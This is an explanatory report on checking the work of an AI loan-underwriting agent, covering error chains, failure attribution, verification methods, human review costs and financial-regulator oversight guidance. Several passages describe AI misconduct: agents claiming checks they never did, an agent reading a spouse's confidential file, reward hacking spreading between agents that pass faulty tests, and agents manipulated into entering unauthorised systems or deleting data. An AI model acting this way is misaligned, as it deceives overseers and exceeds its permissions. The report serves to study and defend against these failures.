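### An early mistake that later steps build on

Suppose a smudge makes the agent read the monthly income on the payslips as 5,600 instead of 5,000. The applicant's debt payments are still 2,300, so the right recommendation is still to decline.

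| Step | What the agent does | Right, given the earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the documents | Yes |
| 2 | Reads the income as 5,600 | No |
| 3 | Finds salary payments of 5,000 and a transfer of 600 from a relative, and counts both as salary | No |
| 4–6 | Gets the credit report, adds up payments of 2,300 and finds the 43% limit | Yes |
| 7 | Divides 2,300 by 5,600 and gets 41% | Yes |
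| 8 | Finds that 41% is within the limit | Yes |
| 9 | Recommends approval | Yes |
| 10 | Writes that payslips and bank statements confirm an income of 5,600 | Yes |

Eight of the ten steps are correct given the steps before them, but the recommendation is wrong. As with the misread debt payments of 2,030, checking the arithmetic and logic does not reveal the error. The failed check in step 3 made the problem worse because the memo can now cite two documents for the wrong figure. This gives a loan officer less reason to open either one.

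Similar chains occur when several agents divide the work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which one agent retrieves an outdated document, which leads to a plausible but wrong plan. A second agent carries out the plan faithfully, and a checker notices the problem late. Replacing the second agent would not fix the problem, even though it produced the faulty work, because the error began with the outdated document.

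Testing each part separately can't show a bank that the whole process works. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions between components even when every component works as its designers intended.

### A right result reached the wrong way

A mistake in the process doesn't always change the result. If the applicant paid 3,000 a month on debts, the true ratio would be 60%. With the misread income it would be 54%, and the agent would still recommend declining, which is the correct decision. A bank that tests only final recommendations would count this run as a success and wouldn't notice that the agent misreads smudged payslips until a misreading changed a decision.

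An agent can also get the right result by doing something it isn't allowed to do. Suppose the payslip is unreadable and the agent finds the applicant's salary in the file of a spouse who banks at the same branch. The income and recommendation are correct, but the bank has used confidential information without permission. A test that compares only the final database with the correct one, as τ-bench does, could miss this, because reading a file doesn't change the database.

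The trace would show that the agent opened the spouse's file, but a reviewer who starts with a correct memo has little reason to check the trace for this.

### Work the agent reports but did not do

Agents sometimes report finishing work they never did. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists "hallucinated completion" among the failures that companies have seen in deployed agents. In the loan case, the agent might be unable to open a locked file of bank statements but still write in the memo that the statements confirm the income.

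A skipped comparison is easy to find if the trace contains no successful attempt to open the statements. It is much harder to find if the agent opened them but never compared the figures, because the trace would show the same file access either way. The only evidence of a comparison might be the agent's own claim that it made one.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classified the failures in its own agents' traces. These included wrongly approving faulty output, with a prevalence of 9.1%, and stopping before the task was complete, at 6.2%. Verification failures strongly predicted that the whole task would fail. An agent's claim to have checked its work is therefore weak evidence unless the bank knows how often such checks are right.

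### What goes wrong in groups of agents

The best-known classification of agent failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They developed its categories by reading traces. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes the resulting dataset as more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven systems for running groups of agents. A language model labelled the full dataset.

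MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports their shares from an earlier analysis of just over 200 traces.

| Group | Share of failures | What it could look like in lending |
|---|---|---|
| The way people set up the system | 42% | The instructions don't say what to do with an unreadable payslip |
| Coordination between agents | 37% | One agent notices the smudge and doesn't tell the agent that calculates the ratio |
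| Checking of the work | 21% | A reviewing agent approves the memo without opening the payslip |

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all these failures, because a system of capable agents can still be badly structured. Models have improved greatly since then, so each group's share of failures has probably changed. The conclusion is still plausible for the first group of failures, since a more capable model can't apply a rule the bank never wrote down.

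MAST covers agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the idea to agents that act for different people or organisations and keep their own private information. Some MAST failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise there, but new ones do. For example, if the bank's agent got the debt figures from an agent at a credit agency, the bank's trace would show the figures but not how the other agent produced them.

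### Finding the step that failed

A bank that knows a memo is wrong still has to find where the agent made the mistake. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can do this. They collected failed runs from 127 groups of agents that were trying to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each of 184 failures.

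The experts looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the payslip case, that mistake is in step 2. Identifying it is useful, but the bank might do better to improve step 3, because a good comparison with the bank statements would catch other misreadings too.

The labelling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their first labels. At that rate, reading the traces of 10,000 loan applications a year would take about 4,600 hours. Loan traces may be shorter, but the bank would also have to work out which runs had failed, while the experts already knew that all of theirs had.

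Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o find the errors by reading the whole log at once, by judging one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results with and without access to the right answer. The short runs had at most 10 steps. The long runs all came from one system, Magentic-One, and had between 5 and 130 steps.

| Method | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step |
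|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| One step at a time | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 20.3% | 44.0% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log was clearly the best way to find the responsible agent, but no method found the right step much more often than guessing. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and for logs of more than 90 steps all three methods found almost none of the right steps. Combining two methods raised step accuracy on the long runs to 12.3%, but used nearly nine times as much text as reading the log once. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, reached 13.8% by judging one step at a time.

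The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure in Magentic-One. A bank could similarly learn that most of its wrong memos start with misread documents, even if it couldn't trust the diagnosis of any one memo.

TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, tests how well models can find and classify the errors in 148 human-annotated traces. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

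All these models are now old, and current ones probably do better, but recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still scores agents and steps separately, because a model can blame the right agent for the wrong step. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the best of four automated judges reached a Cohen's κ of 0.76 when it sorted failures into categories. This statistic measures agreement with people beyond what chance would produce:

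$$\kappa = \frac{\text{actual agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If chance alone would produce 20% agreement, a κ of 0.76 means that the judge and the people agreed on about 81% of failures. That is a good result, but choosing a category is easier than finding the exact step in a long trace.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends ruling out faults in the test and the surrounding software before blaming an agent. The payslip might have been clear until the bank's scanning software compressed it. If the evidence fits several causes equally well, the correct verdict is "unresolved", and getting verdicts from more AI models won't necessarily change that.

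### How shortcuts spread between agents

A bank might run many copies of the loan agent and let them learn from one another's finished files. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round.

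Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told the agent not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could be honest by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting that the test was faulty. It cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

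In the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, 33% of agents in teams cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

Seeing a successful cheat had an even larger effect. Teams shared a record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating, because the record still showed them a method that passed the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

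Honest warnings worked best when they came early. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed that the system had accepted it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

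How an agent responds to an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in mathematics, where a shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, including fraudulent ones that other agents then found.

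Nobody has run this experiment on loan files, but the conditions could easily arise. Suppose the bank's software accepts a file only if the agent has entered an income from the payslips and a matching one from the bank statements. An agent that can't read the statements could enter the payslip figure twice, and the software would accept it. If other agents used that file as an example, the misread income of 5,600 would no longer be an isolated mistake. Every file would show two matching figures, and the bank could not tell from the match whether an agent had opened the statements.

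## Which checks catch errors in an agent's work, and at what cost?

Ordinary software provides the most certain checks on an agent's work. It can recalculate figures and compare them with records at almost no cost, but it can't judge whether a summary is fair. A model can check a whole memo, although it tends to miss some of the errors the agent missed. Human review costs far more and still misses many errors, so it is worth the expense mainly for files that a cheaper check has flagged and just before irreversible steps.

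### Recalculation and reconciliation

Recalculating the debt ratio catches any error in the division, but not a misread income or debt figure. To catch those, the bank has to compare the figure with another record of the same fact, which accountants call reconciliation. Suppose the credit report lists monthly payments of 1,450 on a mortgage, 420 on a car and 430 on credit cards. If the agent records a total of 2,030, software that adds up the three payments finds a difference of 270. A bookkeeper would immediately suspect that two neighbouring digits had been swapped, because that always changes a number by a multiple of nine, and 270 is one.

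The second record has to be independent of the first. An agent that misreads the total on a scanned report may misread the separate payments too. A bank can avoid this by getting the report from the credit agency as data instead of as a scan.

The software should also fetch the second figure itself. In the previous section, the agent counted a relative's transfer of 600 as salary, so its own comparison of the payslips with the bank statements confirmed the wrong income. A program that counted only payments from the employer's account would have found 5,000.

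Checking the documents cannot reveal a debt missing from all of them, such as a loan from a friend, and calculation cannot settle whether a gap in employment matters.

### Rules in formal logic

Many policies contain conditions and exceptions as well as arithmetic. A bank can write these in formal logic and use a solver, a program that applies logic exactly, to test the agent's output against them. The main rule in the loan case would be

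$$\text{approve} \Rightarrow (\text{payments} \le 0.43 \times \text{income}) \ \text{or} \ \text{exception}$$

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. It works roughly like this:

1. The bank supplies its policy, and a language model translates it into logical rules about named facts, such as monthly income.
2. The bank's staff review the rules and test them on examples.
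3. When the agent writes an answer, a language model translates that answer into the same terms.
4. A solver checks whether the translated answer follows from the rules or contradicts them.
5. The service reports what it found.

According to the AWS manual, the checks detect problems but don't block anything. The bank's own software has to decide whether to use the answer, have the agent rewrite it or ask someone.

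If the memo recommends approval with payments of 2,300, an income of 5,000 and no exception, the solver finds a contradiction. If the agent misreads the income as 5,600, the limit rises to 2,408 and the same recommendation passes.

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) advertises the company's automated reasoning checks. The 99% figure is the seller's own, and it is a maximum. "Verification accuracy" is also ambiguous, because a checker could be right in 99% of its verdicts and still give no verdict on many of the statements it receives. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) describes the checks as giving mathematical proof that outputs follow policy, but acknowledges that they need precise rules and don't suit subjective decisions.

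Translation is the weak point, because a language model does it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced a tool for customers who often get ambiguous translations. *VeriCoT* (2025), a research system that checks a model's reasoning in a similar way, lets the translating model add terms when the existing vocabulary can't express a sentence. After three failed attempts, the system marks the step as untranslatable, which could easily happen to a step like "The applicant has a steady work history."

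*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) tests translations of rules into logic without an answer key. A model translates a rule into logic, back into ordinary language, and then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions mean the same thing. Suppose the policy allows payments "up to 43%" of income and the model's back-translation says "below 43%". The solver would find that the two versions disagree about an applicant at exactly 43%. But if the first translation mistakes income after tax for income before tax, and the later ones repeat the mistake, the versions will match despite the error. The researchers tried the method on legal texts with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The main limit on repairs was the model's ability to tell which translation had gone wrong.

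Independent researchers have also found language models unreliable at this kind of precision, although they didn't test Amazon's service. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied the rules that determine who can use which data in cloud systems. Models explained these rules fluently but couldn't reason about their meaning precisely enough, even when working from their own explanations. A bank considering a formal checker should therefore plant errors in old memos and count how many the checker finds.

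Formal rules may be most useful for controlling actions, because a tool call is already structured and needs much less translation into formal logic than a memo does. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each proposed tool call before it runs, using a human-reviewed policy, trusted data about the current state, and the agent's earlier steps. For example, a rule could block any payment unless the file contains a loan officer's approval. The check's guarantee holds only if the policy and the data are correct.

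*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a way to generate these rules from an agent's instructions and its list of tools. A program rejects drafts that contradict themselves or have no effect, and a language model judges whether the rest match the original instructions. A separate program then enforces the finished rules, so nothing the agent writes can override them.

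### Models that score each step

Developers also train models as checkers. These can assess text that no formal rule covers, but they give weaker assurance. *Position* (2026), which favours logical checkers, argues that even strong trained checkers accept wrong answers too often for uses that require a violation rate below 1%.

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), is the best-known early work on scoring individual steps. People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers trained one scorer on these labels and another only on whether the final answer was right. A language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each scorer picked the one it rated highest. The step scorer's choice was right on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the answer scorer's choice and 69.6% for the most common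 answer.

The researchers scored a whole solution by multiplying the estimated chances that each step was right. If each of the loan agent's ten steps has an estimated 98% chance of being right, the solution scores 82%. If the estimate for one step drops to 30%, the score falls to 25%, and the reviewer can see which step to check.

In the payslip example, a scorer that reads only the agent's text would probably rate nearly every step highly, including the incorrect "income: 5,600". It could detect the mistake only if it were also given the payslip. The labels are also expensive, because lending decisions don't have agreed answers as school mathematics problems do, so a bank would have to pay experienced lenders to grade thousands of steps.

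### Model judges

A model judge is a general-purpose model that needs no special training. The bank gives it the memo and a list of criteria and asks for a verdict. Judges can agree closely with experts when the criteria are specific. In APEX-Agents, for example, the judge matched experts on 98.5% of true-or-false criteria.

Agreement is lower on which of two answers is better. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of clear preferences, while people agreed with one another on 81%. They also found several biases. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time. Two weaker judges nearly always preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list.

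In the same study, GPT-4 made 14 errors in 20 attempts to grade mathematics answers. It could solve the problems itself, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it. When it worked out its own answer first and used that as a reference, it made 3 errors. A bank should therefore have the judge read the income and debt payments from the documents before it sees the memo.

GPT-4 is now very old, but newer checkers have related weaknesses. *LPG* (2026) examined models that check text against a list of written rules. Reordering the rules changed the accuracy of models that answer without reasoning first by up to 7.4 percentage points. Models that reason first were more accurate but more than ten times slower. The delay hardly matters for a mortgage decision but could matter for a card payment.

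Model judges do better when they can use tools to look at the evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 55 programming tasks, each with a list of requirements. A judge that could open files and search the finished work agreed with the experts' consensus about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for an ordinary model judge. The judge with tools took about two hours in total, while the three experts needed 86.5 hours. In the loan case, such a judge could check the 2,030 figure against page 2 of the credit report instead of deciding whether it sounds plausible.

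### Why two models are not two independent checks

The bank could also run a second agent on the same application and send the file to a loan officer if the results differ. This would work very well if the agents made their mistakes independently.

Suppose each agent gets a share *p* of files wrong, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always fail on the same files. The share that both get wrong is

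$$p^2 + \rho \, p(1-p)$$

An agent that gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time gets about 183 of 1,000 files wrong. If a second agent were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, both would be wrong on only about 33 files, and comparing their answers could expose 82% of the first agent's errors. But Sánchez found an average correlation of 0.43 between models, and the corrected figure is 0.21. Both agents would be wrong on about 98 files at the higher correlation and about 65 at the lower one. If the bank compared only recommendations to approve or decline, two wrong agents would always agree, so the comparison would expose 46% of the first agent's errors at the higher correlation and 64% at the lower one.

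Comparing the extracted figures is better, because two agents can misread a payslip in different ways. However, models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

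Comparing with random choice makes shared errors look more surprising than they are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people choose them too. The finding still matters to a bank, because an error can go unnoticed when two checkers agree on a false figure, whatever the reason.

Buying the second model from another company only partly avoids shared errors. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A bank that picks the two most accurate models available may therefore get two that make many of the same errors.

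Shared mistakes also affect models used as judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

The best remedy is probably to give the second checker different evidence. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that makes recommendations on financial risk, published draft guidance on AI in June 2026. In it, the FSB advises that comparing systems is most useful when they rely on different data or methods. For example, an agent could read the scanned credit report while ordinary software gets the same data from the credit agency. A smudge on the scan would then affect only the agent.

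### What people catch

People can weigh circumstances that nobody put into a rule, but they miss many plain errors. In an experiment by Raymond Panko, 60 students looked for eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. Those working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. If three people missed errors independently, they would find about 95% between them, so people too seem to miss some of the same errors.

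Human reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A loan officer checking an accurate agent's work is closer to the 1% case. A good automatic check could choose which files the officer reviews, and because errors would be common in those files, the officer might also miss fewer of them.

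Reviewers' accuracy also depends on how the bank presents the material. Vatsa and colleagues built a tool that describes in plain language exactly which requests a set of access rules allows. On the hardest part of a review of rule changes, it raised people's accuracy from 39% to 93%. Software had checked those descriptions, so an agent's unchecked summary of its own work may help much less.

Review is slow when the reviewer has to reconstruct what the agent did. The experts in the previous section spent about 27 minutes on each failed run.

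### When a review pays

Suppose the agent gets 183 of 1,000 loan files wrong, and an automatic checker flags 10% of the files the agent got right. The table compares the results if the checker catches 90% of the agent's errors with the results if it catches only 60% because the two share blind spots.

| | Catches 90% of errors | Catches 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Files sent to loan officers | 246 | 192 |
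| Of these, actually wrong | 165 | 110 |
| Files passed without review | 754 | 808 |
| Of these, actually wrong | 18 | 73 |
| Error rate among passed files | 2.4% | 9% |

The worse checker sends officers fewer files, so a manager who looked only at the officers' workload might think the agent had improved. The bank can tell the difference by having people carefully review a random sample of the files that passed. In a sample of 100, they should find about two errors with the better checker and nine with the worse one.

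A review pays if

$$\text{error probability} \times \text{detection rate} \times \text{loss avoided} > \text{cost of the review}$$

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes of an officer's time at 60 an hour, so it costs 15. The officer catches 70% of wrong files, slightly better than Panko's students did alone, and each error caught saves 500. On average, a review then saves more than it costs if the chance that a file is wrong is above about 4.3%.

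| Pile of files | Chance of an error | Expected saving per review | Worth 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, better checker | 67% | 234 | Yes |
| Passed, better checker | 2.4% | 8 | No |
| Passed, worse checker | 9% | 32 | Yes |

With the better checker, officers would spend about 62 hours on the flagged files and catch 115 errors. Reviewing the other 754 files would take 188 more hours and catch only about 13 more errors. With the worse checker, reviewing the passed files is worthwhile, but the bank won't know this unless it takes the sample.

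Even with the better checker, about 68 wrong files would remain after officers reviewed the flagged ones. The checker would have missed 18 of these, and officers would have approved the other 49 or so. Improving the officers' detection rate would therefore help more than improving the checker further.

The loss in this calculation has to include the harm to an applicant wrongly refused, which doesn't appear in the bank's accounts. Officers also sometimes overturn correct recommendations, which reduces the savings. A bank may have to review some decisions for legal reasons even if reviewing them costs more than it saves.

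A narrow review can catch more errors per hour than a full one. Suppose half of the 183 wrong files contain a misread income or debt figure. An officer who sees each figure beside the part of the document it came from might check both figures in a minute and catch 90% of these errors. Checking all 1,000 files this way would take about 17 hours and catch about 82 errors, or roughly five an hour. The full review of flagged files catches fewer than two an hour.

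### Doubts about a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who approves each of an AI system's decisions before it takes effect. Officials increasingly doubt that this can work for agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum in June that relying on it for all agent actions "is unlikely to be realistic", Reuters reported (Seers, 2026). In the speech, *Agents of change*, she also described how quickly the length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown (Breeden, 2026). When tasks are longer, a reviewer has more steps to check before each approval.

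*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop. Some financial firms agree. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. Firms have a financial interest in this view because reviewers are expensive, but the arithmetic above supports it for low-risk files.

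TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the FSB's draft called it impractical to monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal, and errors can occur before staff can step in. The draft lists six forms of human oversight, and the table shows what each could mean for the loan agent.

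| Form of oversight | Example in lending |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | An officer approves every recommendation |
| AI in the loop | Software monitors the agent and alerts an officer to problems |
| Human on the loop | An officer steps in only when confidence is low or documents conflict |
| Human in command | Managers decide which loans the agent may handle and what it may do |
| Kill switch | Staff can stop the agent or limit it to drafting |
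| Contestability | An applicant can appeal to a person |

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the Board's draft favours high-level control of agents over approval of every decision. The draft expects AI to do more of the monitoring, while people and institutions remain accountable. But a monitoring model may miss the same errors as the agent, so a bank that moves people from individual decisions to general oversight could let more errors through and needs the random samples even more.

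The FSB's final, voluntary guidance, published on 15 October, went further on human approval. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents don't reason like people.

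The officials object to people approving everything, and approval can easily become a formality. The draft recommends looking for reviewers who almost always agree with the agent. In the example with the better checker, two thirds of the flagged files are wrong, so an officer who catches 70% of errors should overturn nearly half of the flagged files. An officer who approves 95% of them is probably not reading them. But even a careful officer would approve about 98% of the passed files, so the bank can learn very little from the approval rate there and would have to plant errors to find out whether officers are reading the files.

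### What a trace has to record

An auditor should be able to tell from the trace what the agent saw and did, and who checked it. The FSB draft suggests recording the agent's reasoning for each decision it makes alone, the tools and data it used, and the outcome, including how the agent judged its own success. It also recommends keeping the versions of the instructions and the model's settings. A bank would need further records to reconstruct a loan decision.

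| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, instructions and lending policy | Did the agent apply the 43% limit or last year's 48%? |
| Each document as the agent received it | Was the payslip already unreadable? |
| Each tool call, with its result and time | Did the agent open the bank statements, or a spouse's file? |
| The agent's stated reasons | Why did it count the transfer as salary? |
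| The result of every check, including failures | Did software flag the income before someone overrode the warning? |
| The reviewer's name, the documents they opened and their changes | Did the officer look at the credit report? |
| The final state of the bank's systems | Did the refusal letter go out, and to whom? |

The software around the agent should write this record, because agents sometimes report work they never did. Neither the agent nor the staff it works with should be able to edit the record afterwards. The agent's stated reasons are the least reliable part, as the fourth section explains, so an auditor should treat the tool calls as evidence and the stated reasons as the agent's own account.

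A good trace also helps catch misuse as it happens. The draft recommends looking for agents that read more customer records than their task requires. Software could raise an alarm when the loan agent opens any file that doesn't belong to the applicant. This would catch the search of the spouse's file even if the memo was correct.

If a supplier controls the logs, the bank needs a contract that gives it the information in time. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that US securities regulators have no AI-specific record retention requirements, but lawyers and compliance executives on an industry panel said existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

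### Where to put the checks

A check is most useful just before a step the bank can't easily undo. Reading a payslip or drafting a memo does no lasting harm, so the bank can let the agent do these freely and check the results later. Three steps in the loan process need a check beforehand.

The earliest step to check is the agent's request for a credit report. A formal credit inquiry can appear on the applicant's record, where other lenders see it, even though the request looks like routine reading. Before the request goes out, software should confirm that the applicant has agreed to it and that the name and date of birth match the application.

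Before the letter goes to the applicant, software should have recalculated the ratio and reconciled the income and debt payments, ideally as soon as the agent extracted them, because every later step depends on these figures. A refusal may send the applicant to a more expensive lender, and a later apology won't reverse that. If the figures conflict, or the decision depends on an exception, the file should go to an officer before the letter is sent.

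Paying out the loan needs the strictest control. The FSB draft suggests requiring human approval or two authorisations for payments above a set value, and denying agents direct access to payment systems. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, similarly proposes monitoring and controlling agents through financial infrastructure. The payment system can block a transfer even if nobody understands why the agent requested it.

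Removing an agent's permission to take actions it never needs, such as deleting records, is safer than reviewing each request, and it requires no reviewer. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests by a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent in the tests tried to delete data files.

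Delaying payment can give the bank more time to catch a mistake. If the bank holds approved loans for a day before paying them out, software can check the agent's figures overnight against fresh data from the credit agency, and an officer can still cancel the payment in the morning.
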